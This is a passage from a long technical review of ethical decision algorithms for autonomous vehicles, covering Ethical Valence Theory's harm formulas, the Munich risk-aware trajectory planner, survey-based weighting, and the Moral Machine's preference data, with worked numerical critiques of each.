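P is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The constant is 2 when P is 50%, 10 when P is 90%, and 100 when P is 99%, and it has no upper limit. Combining the constant with the curve from Monfort and Mueller shows how fast the harm to an adult pedestrian would grow. The bottom two rows extend the curve beyond most of their data.

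| Impact speed | Chance of serious injury | Constant | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 7% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 50 km/h | 55% | 2.2 | 31 |
| 80 km/h | 95% | 20 | 437 |
| 100 km/h | 99% | 116 | 3,226 |

A 1% chance of hitting someone at 100 km/h then has an expected harm of about 32, more than hitting someone at 50 km/h for certain. A car that minimized expected harm would choose the certain collision, with its 55% chance of a serious injury, to avoid a 1% chance of the faster one. Some steepness is justified because a faster impact is more likely to kill. But once a death is practically certain, extra speed can't make the outcome much worse, and a harm scale that stops at 1 reflects this.

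The worked example avoids this result because it barely uses the formula. Dividing the published harms by the changes in speed gives a constant of 1 below the thresholds and about 1.11 above them, the formula's value for a risk of 10%. Evans and colleagues say their method of estimating the constant is imperfect because of a lack of crash data. With Monfort and Mueller's curve, the constant for a pedestrian hit at 14.1 meters a second would be about 2.3, and the harm would be 32 instead of the published 15.7. Such errors have fairly little effect on the profiles, which mostly compare one road user's harm under different actions, but they would matter much more in a sum over several road users.

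### From ranks to numbers

Three years later, the same group made valences numerical again. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes a valence as a weight added to a person's claim, and one of its rules is the weighted sum from the first section. The weights also affect ordinary driving, since the car would slow down or keep a greater distance near someone whose claim is stronger than its passengers' claims.

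The chapter also offers a rule that minimizes the largest weighted harm, provided the harm to everyone else stays below a danger threshold, and another that discourages unequal outcomes. An earlier test without valences shows how discouraging inequality can go wrong. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020), de Moura, Chatila and colleagues simulated a car caught between two pedestrians and an oncoming vehicle. Their egalitarian rule multiplied each road user's expected harm by the square of its distance from the average, then added the results. An action expected to hit one pedestrian scored 50.00, and one expected to hit both scored 46.05, so the car chose to hit both. This raised the total expected harm from 5.8 to 10.8, but the rule favored it because injuring the second pedestrian brought the first one's injury closer to the average. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge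 that this rule had worse consequences than the two others they tried.

Evans and colleagues suggest finding the weights by first agreeing on a set of standard cases and the desired result in each, then searching for the range of weights that comes closest to producing those results. They would fit the ethical weights before other settings, such as those for travel time, so that later adjustments don't undo the ethical ones.

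### What agreed cases can justify

Each agreed case limits the weights. If a panel decides that the car should swerve in the two-option example, the passenger's weight must be below 1.2. If it also decides that the car should go straight when the passenger's expected harm would be 0.30 and a single pedestrian's 0.27, the weight must be above 0.9. Any weight between 0.9 and 1.2 fits both decisions. But if the passenger faces 0.40 and the pedestrian 0.42, the choice switches at a weight of 1.05, so two cars calibrated on the same cases could make opposite choices.

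More cases would narrow the range or show that no weight fits. If the panel also wants the car to go straight when the passenger faces 0.20 and a pedestrian 0.26, the passenger's weight would have to exceed 1.3, which contradicts the first answer. Like the four medical cases in MedEthEx that no linear weights could fit, the contradiction would suggest that the panel cares about something the sum leaves out.

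An advantage of this method is that people who disagree about moral theory can often agree about a case, and a regulator could publish the cases for anyone to check. But the cases everyone agrees on will tend to leave a wide range of weights possible, and narrowing that range would require using disputed cases.

A fitted weight can also hide a mistake in the injury model. If the harm formula rates pedestrians' injuries at half their true size, as it may at 14.1 meters a second, the calibration will roughly double the pedestrians' weight to match the panel's answers. This increase only corrects the formula's error, but it can look like a moral priority. If an engineer later fixes the formula without refitting the weight, the car will favor pedestrians about twice as much as the panel intended.

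Calibration can therefore show that a car's choices are consistent with certain verdicts, but the verdicts need a separate justification. The military program that fitted its weights to expert ratings had the same limitation. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects more broadly to validating decision-making algorithms on moral dilemmas, arguing that this misunderstands what philosophers use dilemmas for. His objection is strongest if a manufacturer cites a good score on the standard cases as proof that its car is ethical. It is weaker if the cases only record what a legislature has decided for reasons it has given.

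### The conflict with anti-discrimination rules

In their 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues concede that their theory "quite clearly discriminates between different road users" and that most of the prominent ethical guidelines condemn this. They cite the German ban on using personal features, which they think would leave little to rank by except the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian. Ranking people by how vulnerable their way of traveling makes them might still be allowed. They also ask how anyone could ensure that the data behind valences are fair, and what to do if the data threaten civil rights. The 2023 chapter adds that a valence shouldn't measure popularity, but gives no test for telling a legitimate public expectation from a bias.

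Age is a particular problem because it can count twice. Older people are more easily injured, which strengthens their claims, and a society may also rank them higher or lower for being old. Evans and colleagues warn designers and survey researchers to keep these effects separate. If a survey respondent spares an elderly pedestrian because the pedestrian is frail, and the designer records that answer as a valence, the car will count frailty in both the harm formula and the rank.

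In the worked example, who gets hurt may depend on one person's age. The Citroën outranks the BMW only because its second occupant is elderly (65 or over in this ranking). If that person were 64, the Citroën would no longer outrank the BMW, and the egoist car at 15 meters a second would have to protect only the child on foot. The child's expected harm is 1.6 whether the car hits the wall or the Citroën. If the egoist profile breaks ties as the altruist one does, the car would hit the Citroën instead of the wall, lowering its own passengers' expected harm from 14.2 to 7.9 and raising that of the Citroën's occupants from 0 to 15.1. Removing age from the ranking, as the German rules require, would have the same result.

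## The Munich trajectory planner: four principles in one cost function

Ethical Valence Theory controls the car only when every available action would lead to a collision. A planner from the Technical University of Munich applies its ethical weights all the time, even when the car is only deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, whose code is public. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds further simulations and a survey for setting the weights. Derek Leben, whose algorithm protects whoever is worst off, was one of its examiners.

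The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, certain to collide if the predictions are right, riskier than a set maximum, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best level that isn't empty.
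4. It follows the cheapest path for a tenth of a second and starts again.

### From paths to risks

The candidate paths differ in where the car ends up across the road and how fast it is going by then. To predict what everyone else will do, a neural network takes in a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past movement. For every tenth of a second, it produces a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The probability of a collision at time t is the share of that distribution that falls inside the space the car would occupy:

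p(t) ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y, t) dx dy

Here f is the predicted density, adjusted for the other road user's shape, and the integral runs over the car's outline. If H is the harm that the collision would cause to road user i, the risk to i from the whole path is the highest value reached at any moment:

Rᵢ = max over t of pᵢ(t) × Hᵢ(t)

Geisslinger takes the maximum because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent, so adding them would count the same danger several times. But the maximum can be too low. If twenty moments each carried an independent 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision would be about 18%, while the formula would use 1%.

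The probabilities cover only uncertainty about other people's movements. They leave out sensor errors and any difference between the planned path and the one the car drives. The bell curve also never falls to zero, so it assigns some probability to places a vehicle can't reach, such as the far side of a barrier.

### A harm curve fitted to crashes

Like Ethical Valence Theory, the planner estimates harm from how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

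Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The masses are m, the speeds are v, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula turns this into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. Geisslinger estimated the constants from a US government database of crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and people not enclosed by a vehicle. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Crashes on the driver's side appeared more harmful in the data than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger gave both sides the same constant.

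Since H is itself a probability, multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the chance that the person suffers a serious injury. This curve has much better evidence behind it than Pickering and Burnham's factorials, but it measures something narrower, and an injury beyond the serious level doesn't count for more. A person certain to suffer a level 3 injury and a person certain to die both count as 1, whereas the US transport department counts them as 0.105 and 1. In principle, the planner would therefore let one person die to spare two others a level 3 injury. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against a lifelong disability because they didn't think anyone could settle that in general.

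The car's sensors also can't detect how many people are inside another vehicle, so the planner counts a full minibus as one road user, the same as a lone cyclist. The Ethical Valence Theory program has the same limitation.

### The maximum acceptable risk

A path is valid only if its risk doesn't exceed a limit, R_max. If any paths meet the limit, the planner has to choose one of them. If none do, it ignores speed and comfort and looks for the path with the lowest risk cost.

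Geisslinger demonstrates this with a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because it accepts more risk the further its speed falls below its target. With a limit of one in ten million, the overtaking paths become invalid and the car stays behind, without needing a specific rule about scooters. The planner does have to look far enough ahead. When it planned only one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking before it began.

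### Four principles in one sum

The cost of a valid path combines its risk cost with costs for lost time and discomfort. The risk cost has four terms. In these terms, n is the number of risks on the planner's list.

| Principle | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | J_B = Σ Rᵢ / n | Average risk |
| Equality | J_E = Σ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (n(n − 1)/2), over all pairs | Average difference between two risks |
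| Maximin | J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ | Greatest harm in any possible collision |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ | Risk to people who are responsible for it |

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first term is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of entries. In the ethics of risk, "Bayes" means minimizing expected harm and does not refer to updating beliefs. The exponent γ in the third term is at least 1 and reduces most harm values.

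The fourth term works as a weight on persons, although it looks like a separate principle. Combining it with the first gives (w_B / n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ, so someone with a responsibility of 0.4 counts for 0.6 in the average. With only the Bayes and responsibility terms, the car in the two-option example would drive at the pedestrians instead of swerving if each of them had a responsibility above about 0.17.

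To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist counts as responsible for avoiding it. Motor vehicles also get a small amount of responsibility however they behave, because their mass makes them dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues agree with Kauppinen that responsibility is hard to judge, and accept that the car will have only limited information about it. They leave the size of each r to later research.

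If the subtracted term outweighed the first term, the car would have a reason to endanger people who break the rules. Geisslinger's dissertation prevents this by keeping r below 1 and dividing by n. The formula printed in 2022 lacks the division, so with five entries on the list, anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 would have a negative weight in the average.

The equality term carries a similar danger. Suppose two people face risks of 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 0.20 and the difference is 0.20. If the second person's risk rises to 0.30, the average rises to 0.30 and the difference falls to zero. With equal weights on the two terms, the total falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so the planner would prefer a change that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. The 2022 simulations used equal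 weights for all the principles they tested.

### Nine questions for 247 people

Someone still has to choose the weights. Geisslinger ran an online survey based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. Each of its nine questions showed two people and two options, with a probability and a size of harm for each person. There were no cars, roads or pedestrians. The sixth question was:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 |
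|---|---|---|
| A | Certain harm of 0.6 | Certain harm of 0.4 |
| B | No harm | 20% chance of a harm of 1.0 |

The average risk is 0.50 under A and 0.10 under B. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.20 under both, and the greatest harm is 0.6 under A and 1.0 under B. Someone who uses the cost function will therefore choose A only if they give maximin more weight than average risk. Each of the other answers limits the weights similarly. A program searched for the three weights, adding up to 1, that conflicted least with a respondent's nine answers.

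Geisslinger excluded 26 of the 273 participants for answering at least one question in under two seconds. Among the remaining 247, the mean weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Participants disagreed widely about maximin, with individual weights spread over about 85 percentage points, and they were divided on the sixth question. Geisslinger calls the mean a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests that a future survey should ask people which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer.

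The sample isn't representative of road users in general. Geisslinger recruited respondents through LinkedIn and a journal article. About 80% were men, and most were young and German.

The low weight for equality is also less informative than it looks. In the fifth question, option A gave one person a 60% chance of a harm of 0.8 and the other a certain harm of 0.5. Option B gave the first a 30% chance of a harm of 0.1 and the second a 70% chance of a harm of 0.5. B is better for both people, and A's only advantage is that their expected harms are almost equal. Most respondents' choices implied little weight for equality, but many egalitarians would also refuse to harm two people more just to make them equal.

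For 80.6% of respondents, some set of weights fitted all nine answers. Random answers would fit only about 7% of the time, which means that roughly 36 of the 512 possible answer patterns fit. This is decent evidence that the three principles capture how these people chose, but the comparison with random answers slightly overstates it, because anyone who avoids plainly worse options, like A in the fifth question, will do better than chance. The fit was poor for 11.7% of respondents, none of whom explained their choices when asked.

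### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and handmade traffic situations. Many of the handmade ones are deliberately difficult. In a 2023 competition on such scenes, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenes in one phase and 50% in the other. The table shows the total harm from all the collisions. "Vulnerable" is the part of the harm to others that fell on people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

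| Planner | Own car | Others | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner counts only the risk to its own car, but it still caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the planner without a risk term. Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all, since avoiding collisions to reduce the risk to the car also avoids hitting people.

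Switching from selfish to survey weights cut the harm to vulnerable road users by 56%, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the self-driving car, whose harm rose by 0.51. But people in other vehicles, who had not chosen the car's settings, bore about twice as much of the shift as the car did. Their harm, calculated by subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for harm to others, rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23.

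The small differences between the top three planners are weak evidence about which is better. One unit of harm is roughly one serious injury, so their totals differ by less than one serious injury across 2,000 scenes, and a single crash could reverse their order. The much larger totals for equality and maximin are harder to attribute to chance.

The limit on acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between selfish and survey weights. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the planner with survey weights reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the gap between that planner and the selfish one. A stricter limit of one in a million reduced it slightly less, to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles, which followed fixed tracks and never braked for the car, so driving slowly or stopping could cause a crash.

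The fixed tracks also prevented Geisslinger from testing responsibility. A simulated driver who runs into the back of a stationary car would normally be at fault. But if that driver can't react, only the self-driving car can prevent the crash, so it makes little sense to discount the other driver's risk on the grounds of responsibility.

Planners with different weights mostly chose similar paths, and Geisslinger found that it was hard to tell the ethical and selfish versions apart by watching a single scene. In some scenes, though, the best path under one principle was more than 10 meters away from the best path under another after two seconds.

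### A maximin weight of 8%

The two-option example helps explain why maximin did so badly. These are the three costs for the two pedestrians and the passenger, with γ set to 1 and each person counted as one entry on the list.

| Term | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Average difference | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Greatest harm | 0.600 | 1.000 |

Suppose the planner uses only Bayes and maximin, with a weight of w on maximin and 1 − w on Bayes. Swerving is better by 0.033 on average risk and worse by 0.4 on greatest harm. The two actions tie when 0.033 × (1 − w) = 0.4 × w, which gives w = 1/13, or about 7.7%. A maximin weight of 10%, which a designer might consider a minor correction, would therefore be enough to make the planner reject swerving.

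The maximin term has so much influence because it ignores how likely a collision is. Average risk multiplies each harm by its probability and averages the results over everyone, but the maximin term uses the greatest harm without either reduction. If swerving endangered the passenger with a probability of only 1% instead of 50%, the greatest harm would still be 1.0. With the survey's three weights, the cost would be 0.339 for going straight and 0.350 for swerving, so the car would still drive at the pedestrians, each of whom has an even chance of injury. Reducing the passenger's danger to one in a million wouldn't change the decision, because the maximin term alone adds 0.347 to the cost of swerving.

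Leben's algorithm would swerve in this case, because it compares people's overall chances of survival, and a remote danger barely lowers the passenger's. Like Leben, Geisslinger and colleagues trace their term to Rawls, but they wanted one principle to cover severity separately from probability. They minimize the chance of serious injury if a collision happens, however unlikely the collision is.

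In traffic, this probably makes the car steer away from the worst possible crash and toward milder ones that are much more likely. The bell curves may add to the problem because they never reach zero, so even practically impossible collisions get some probability. A maximin planner that ignored collisions below a minimum probability might have done better, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

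The exponent γ is meant to keep the maximin term from dominating the others. With survey weights, the average risk to the simulated car was about 3 in 100,000, so an ordinary harm of 0.3 would be far larger than the other terms. Raised to the power of 5, it becomes 0.0024, and raised to the power of 10, it becomes 0.000006. Geisslinger chose the exponent by experiment, to bring the maximin costs into a range similar to the others. The exponent therefore has at least as much effect as the weight beside it. Respondents weren't asked about it, and the survey questions used harms without an exponent, so the 34.7% maximin share in the survey doesn't have the same meaning in the planner.

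The exponent doesn't shrink all harms equally either, because a harm of 1.0 stays at 1.0 whatever the power. In the two-option example, setting γ to 5 reduces the pedestrians' greatest harm from 0.6 to 0.08 and leaves the passenger's unchanged. The switching weight for maximin then falls from 7.7% to 3.5%, so a setting meant to limit the term's influence increases it.

### Bystanders who change the decision

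Oddly, people whom neither action endangers can affect the planner's decision. Including them on its list lowers the average risk, because their own risks are zero, but doesn't change the greatest harm. With n people on the list, the maximin weight that reverses the decision in the two-option example is 1/(4n + 1), which falls as n grows.

| People on the list | Uninvolved bystanders | Switching weight for maximin |
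|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 7 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 17 | 1.2% |

At a maximin weight of 5%, the car swerves if it detects only the three people in danger, but goes straight if it also detects two people on the far pavement. The danger is the same in both cases, and a longer-range sensor could be enough to make the car detect the two extra people.

The same division affects how the planner trades risk against time. Suppose a faster path adds 0.001 to a cyclist's risk. The average risk rises by 0.0005 if the list has two entries and by 0.0001 if it has ten, but the time saved is worth the same in both cases. All else equal, the car will accept more risk to the cyclist on a busy street than on a quiet one.

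Geisslinger divides by n so that a given set of weights means the same thing however many people are around. That is a reasonable aim, but adding up the risks instead would avoid both problems. The switching weight in the example would be 20% with any number of bystanders, and the planner would drive more cautiously where it endangers more people, which seems right. The maximin weight would have to be retuned, because the sum grows with the number of people in danger while the greatest harm doesn't.

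### Training a car on the same costs

Geisslinger also worked with Franziska Poszler and Christoph Lütge on a five-step decision model for self-driving cars, which includes a checklist of values that others still have to make concrete. Unlike the checklist, the planner can't run until someone has entered a number for each value.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the Munich harm curve and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms in a different way. They train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. The ethical costs apply during this training. The program has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit:

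maximize reward, subject to cost ≤ η

They trained it on 1,300 scenes based on recorded US traffic and tested it on 75 others. "Selfish" training again counted only the risk to the car. The table shows average risks.

| Training | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
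| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

As in Munich, including any risk cost helped everyone, and counting the risk to other people helped those people further. At the two stricter limits, ethical training also left the car safer than selfish training did. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that considerate driving benefits the driver too. That may be true, but the results varied a lot from scene to scene. With a limit of 0.6, the standard deviation of the risk to others was about 0.07 under both kinds of training, more than twice the difference in risk between them. The quality of the learning also seems to matter about as much as the choice of ethical cost. When they used a simpler network without memory and the same limit, ethical training produced a higher risk to others than selfish training,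 0.213 against 0.158.

Li and Okhrin say that their ethical cost treats all road users equally, but the reward also contains weights. The program loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road, and it gains 25 for reaching its destination. On their own, these figures make hitting a pedestrian as bad as driving off an empty road. The trained car won't necessarily behave that way, because the ethical cost and the other rewards change the balance. However, an auditor who looked only at the ethical cost would miss these weights.

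Training also makes it harder to find a switching weight. In the Munich planner, a researcher can change a number and recalculate the choice by hand. Because a trained network contains no such number, the researcher would have to train it again with different weights and see what it does.

### Risk as other people see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. In their example, a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car's sensors may show that the gap is safe, but the other driver did not know the car was there.

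Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each encounter, the risk to the car as the car estimates it and the risk to the other road user as that person would estimate it. To get the collective cost, it averages the two risks, averages the results over everyone nearby, and adds them up over the planning period. If both sides were equally uncertain, this would be close to the Munich planner's Bayes term. Unlike that term, it counts a person who can't predict the car as being at greater risk. In one simulated merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

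The Munich planner's harm curve gives each road user a separate value based on mass and protection, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are wrong to say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. They are right that it doesn't consider what other people can see.

It is less clear whether the study's measure still captures expected harm. Being surprised by a car is unpleasant and can lead a driver to brake or swerve dangerously. But nobody in the simulations reacted to the car, so another driver's uncertainty couldn't make a crash more likely. The reduction in risk to others is therefore a reduction in risk as those people would have judged it, and the study doesn't count injuries. A designer might well want to give weight to other people's fear or surprise, but listing it as a separate harm with its own weight would be clearer than including it in the probability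 of a collision.

### Publishing the weights

Outsiders can check these weights only if the manufacturer discloses them. Geisslinger noted in 2023 that operators such as Waymo and Cruise were publishing reports on their safety concepts, largely voluntarily, and proposed similar disclosures about ethics. Companies may object that full disclosure would help their competitors, so Geisslinger leaves open whether they should publish their code or only a statement of the values behind it.

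Two manufacturers could both say that they combine average risk, equality and protection of the worst off, and their cars could still make opposite choices in the two-option example. Even knowing the three weights wouldn't be enough to predict a car's choice, because the exponent, the list of people included in the average and the limit on acceptable risk can each change the outcome.

Geisslinger's other proposal doesn't require looking inside the software, so it would also work for trained networks. Regulators could build a library of test scenes in which the principles recommend clearly different paths, and observe what each car does. The tests would also reveal a car that changes its path because of two bystanders, but only if someone ran the same scene with and without them. Regulators would still have to decide which choices count as a pass.

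## The Moral Machine and later surveys: weights read off people's choices

Geisslinger set weights for the Munich planner by asking 247 people to choose between abstract risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already asked far more people about imagined crashes. In June 2016 they opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone can judge what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.6 million of these judgments from 233 countries and territories.

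In each dilemma, the car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members. A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 compare characters by sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and number, with two dilemmas for each. The program also varies three more factors at random, for nine in all: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

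For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often users spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 0.49. Because a dilemma about age spares one group and kills the other, users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favored people crossing legally, women, the fit, and people of high status. They only slightly favored pedestrians over passengers.

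A car could not use any of these figures as a weight, because they measure how often people favored the young, not how many older lives they would give up for a young one. Suppose everyone would save one child over one adult but not over two adults. In one-against-one dilemmas, the difference would be 1.0, the highest possible. Now suppose half the population would save one child over a hundred adults, and the other half picks at random. The difference would be only 0.5, although the first half of this population values a child far more than anyone in the previous example does.

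The answers don't settle the two-option example either. Every character the car hits dies for certain, so no user compared an injury of 0.6 with a death, or a 50% risk with a certainty. Awad and colleagues concede that such certainty is unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America and places with French influence, including France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Users in the Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker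 preference for sparing humans over pets.

Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to people breaking such rules. Users in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. Users' personal characteristics mattered much less. Nearly 493,000 users reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

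The users chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a plain worldwide average would mostly reflect the countries where the site was popular.

### Turning clicks into utilities

In 2018, Richard Kim, who also helped analyze the Moral Machine's data for Awad and colleagues, proposed with other researchers a way to infer exchange rates from the answers. They described each character by features such as being human, young or female, and gave every feature a weight. A character's utility is the sum of the weights of their features, and a group's utility is the sum over its members. The larger the difference in utility between two groups, the more likely the user is to spare the better-scoring one:

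P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two groups. Statisticians call this a logit model, and they fit it by finding the weights, or coefficients, that make the observed answers most probable.

A session's 13 answers are too few to determine many weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that people's weights cluster around their community's average, and used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the individual weights and the average together. The more questions someone answers, the more their estimated weights depend on their own choices rather than on the average.

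The model assumes that people add up the weights of the characters in a group. It would assign additive weights even to a respondent who follows maximin or limited aggregation, and those weights would misdescribe how that person thinks. The mistake is hard to detect in the Moral Machine's data, because everyone in a losing group dies and there are no minor injuries to leave out.

### Why only ratios carry meaning

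The size of a logit coefficient depends on both how much a feature matters to people and how consistently they answer. The table shows two invented respondents.

| | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of an adult | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Utility of a child | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Saves one child over one adult | 73% | 56% |
| Saves one child over two adults | 27% | 44% |

Respondent 1's coefficients are four times as large as Respondent 2's, but both respondents treat a child as worth 1.5 adults. Both usually save one child over one adult, and two adults over one child. Respondent 2 answers less predictably, perhaps because they were tired or found the questions hard. Comparing only the coefficients for children, 3.0 and 0.75, would wrongly suggest that Respondent 1 cares four times as much about children.

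This causes trouble when researchers combine respondents. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the Moral Machine's designers, turned the answers of 1.3 million users into a voting rule. They fitted a model similar to the logit to each user and averaged the coefficients. In a new dilemma, the averaged model predicts how the voters would rank the options, and the car takes the option that would win the vote. They proved that, for models of this kind, many standard voting rules pick the same winner, the option with the highest average utility. The car can therefore find the winner almost instantly, without simulating a million voters.

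Averaging raw coefficients gives more influence to people with large ones. Suppose three voters must choose between saving one child and saving two adults.

| Voter | Adult | Child | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | Child, by 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | Adults, by 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | Adults, by 1 |
| Average | 2 | 4.67 | Child, by 0.67 |

Two of the three would save the adults, but the averaged model saves the child. A may care more than the others or may only answer more consistently, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. A designer could rescale everyone's weights so that an adult counts as 1. The child would then be worth 3, 1 and 1 to the three voters, an average of 1.67, and the car would save the adults. But rescaling assumes that an adult's life matters equally to all three, which is the kind of comparison between people that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

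### Six attributes and 89 people

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used a logit model to produce weights that a car could apply. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two who failed checks. The remaining 87 each judged 24 dilemmas that varied in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, whether the car breaks the law, and damage to the environment.

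The resulting decision rule has two stages. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or a death, the car takes the milder one, whatever else is at stake. Otherwise it compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for minor cases and another for grave ones. The 87 participants never had to choose between a minor and a grave outcome, so their answers don't support the first stage, which is the most important. Gros and colleagues based that stage on a pilot study with ten people, who consistently put physical harm first.

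They also compare coefficients across the two sets of weights, although they estimated the sets separately. A negative coefficient makes an option less attractive.

| Attribute | Grave cases | Minor cases |
|---|---|---|
| Victim bears no responsibility | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Car seriously breaks the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Gros and colleagues conclude from the top row that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. But the coefficient could also have risen because people answered more consistently in grave cases, so it is safer to compare weights within each column. From minor to grave cases, responsibility rises from 0.7 to 3.2 times the weight of environmental damage, but only from 0.7 to 1.0 times the weight of a serious violation. Both comparisons support the conclusion, though to very different degrees. Gros and colleagues also write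 that the law carries greater relative weight in minor cases, which is true relative to responsibility but false relative to the environment.

In grave cases, a serious injury has a weight of +0.46 and a death has −0.70. Every option in these cases included one or the other, so only the gap of 1.15 between the weights is meaningful, and the positive weight does not mean that people favored serious injury. This gap is smaller than the gap of 1.90 between a victim with no responsibility and one who is fully responsible. The model therefore predicts that, with everything else equal, people would choose to kill the fully responsible person rather than seriously injure the innocent one about 68% of the time.

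The participants would probably not endorse this. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, and only 15% said the same of responsibility. The coefficients come from the fuller version of the model, and Gros and colleagues later removed some that overlapped too much to estimate separately. The simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so a single set of weights can't fit the group well.

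### Choices made by language models

Researchers can fit the same kind of model to answers from software. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in South Korea, China and the Netherlands, tested five language models released in 2023 and 2024. Each had to choose between passengers and pedestrians in 13,122 dilemmas. The dilemmas covered every combination of three group sizes, three age mixes, three sex ratios and three levels of fatality risk on each side, with pedestrians crossing either legally or illegally.

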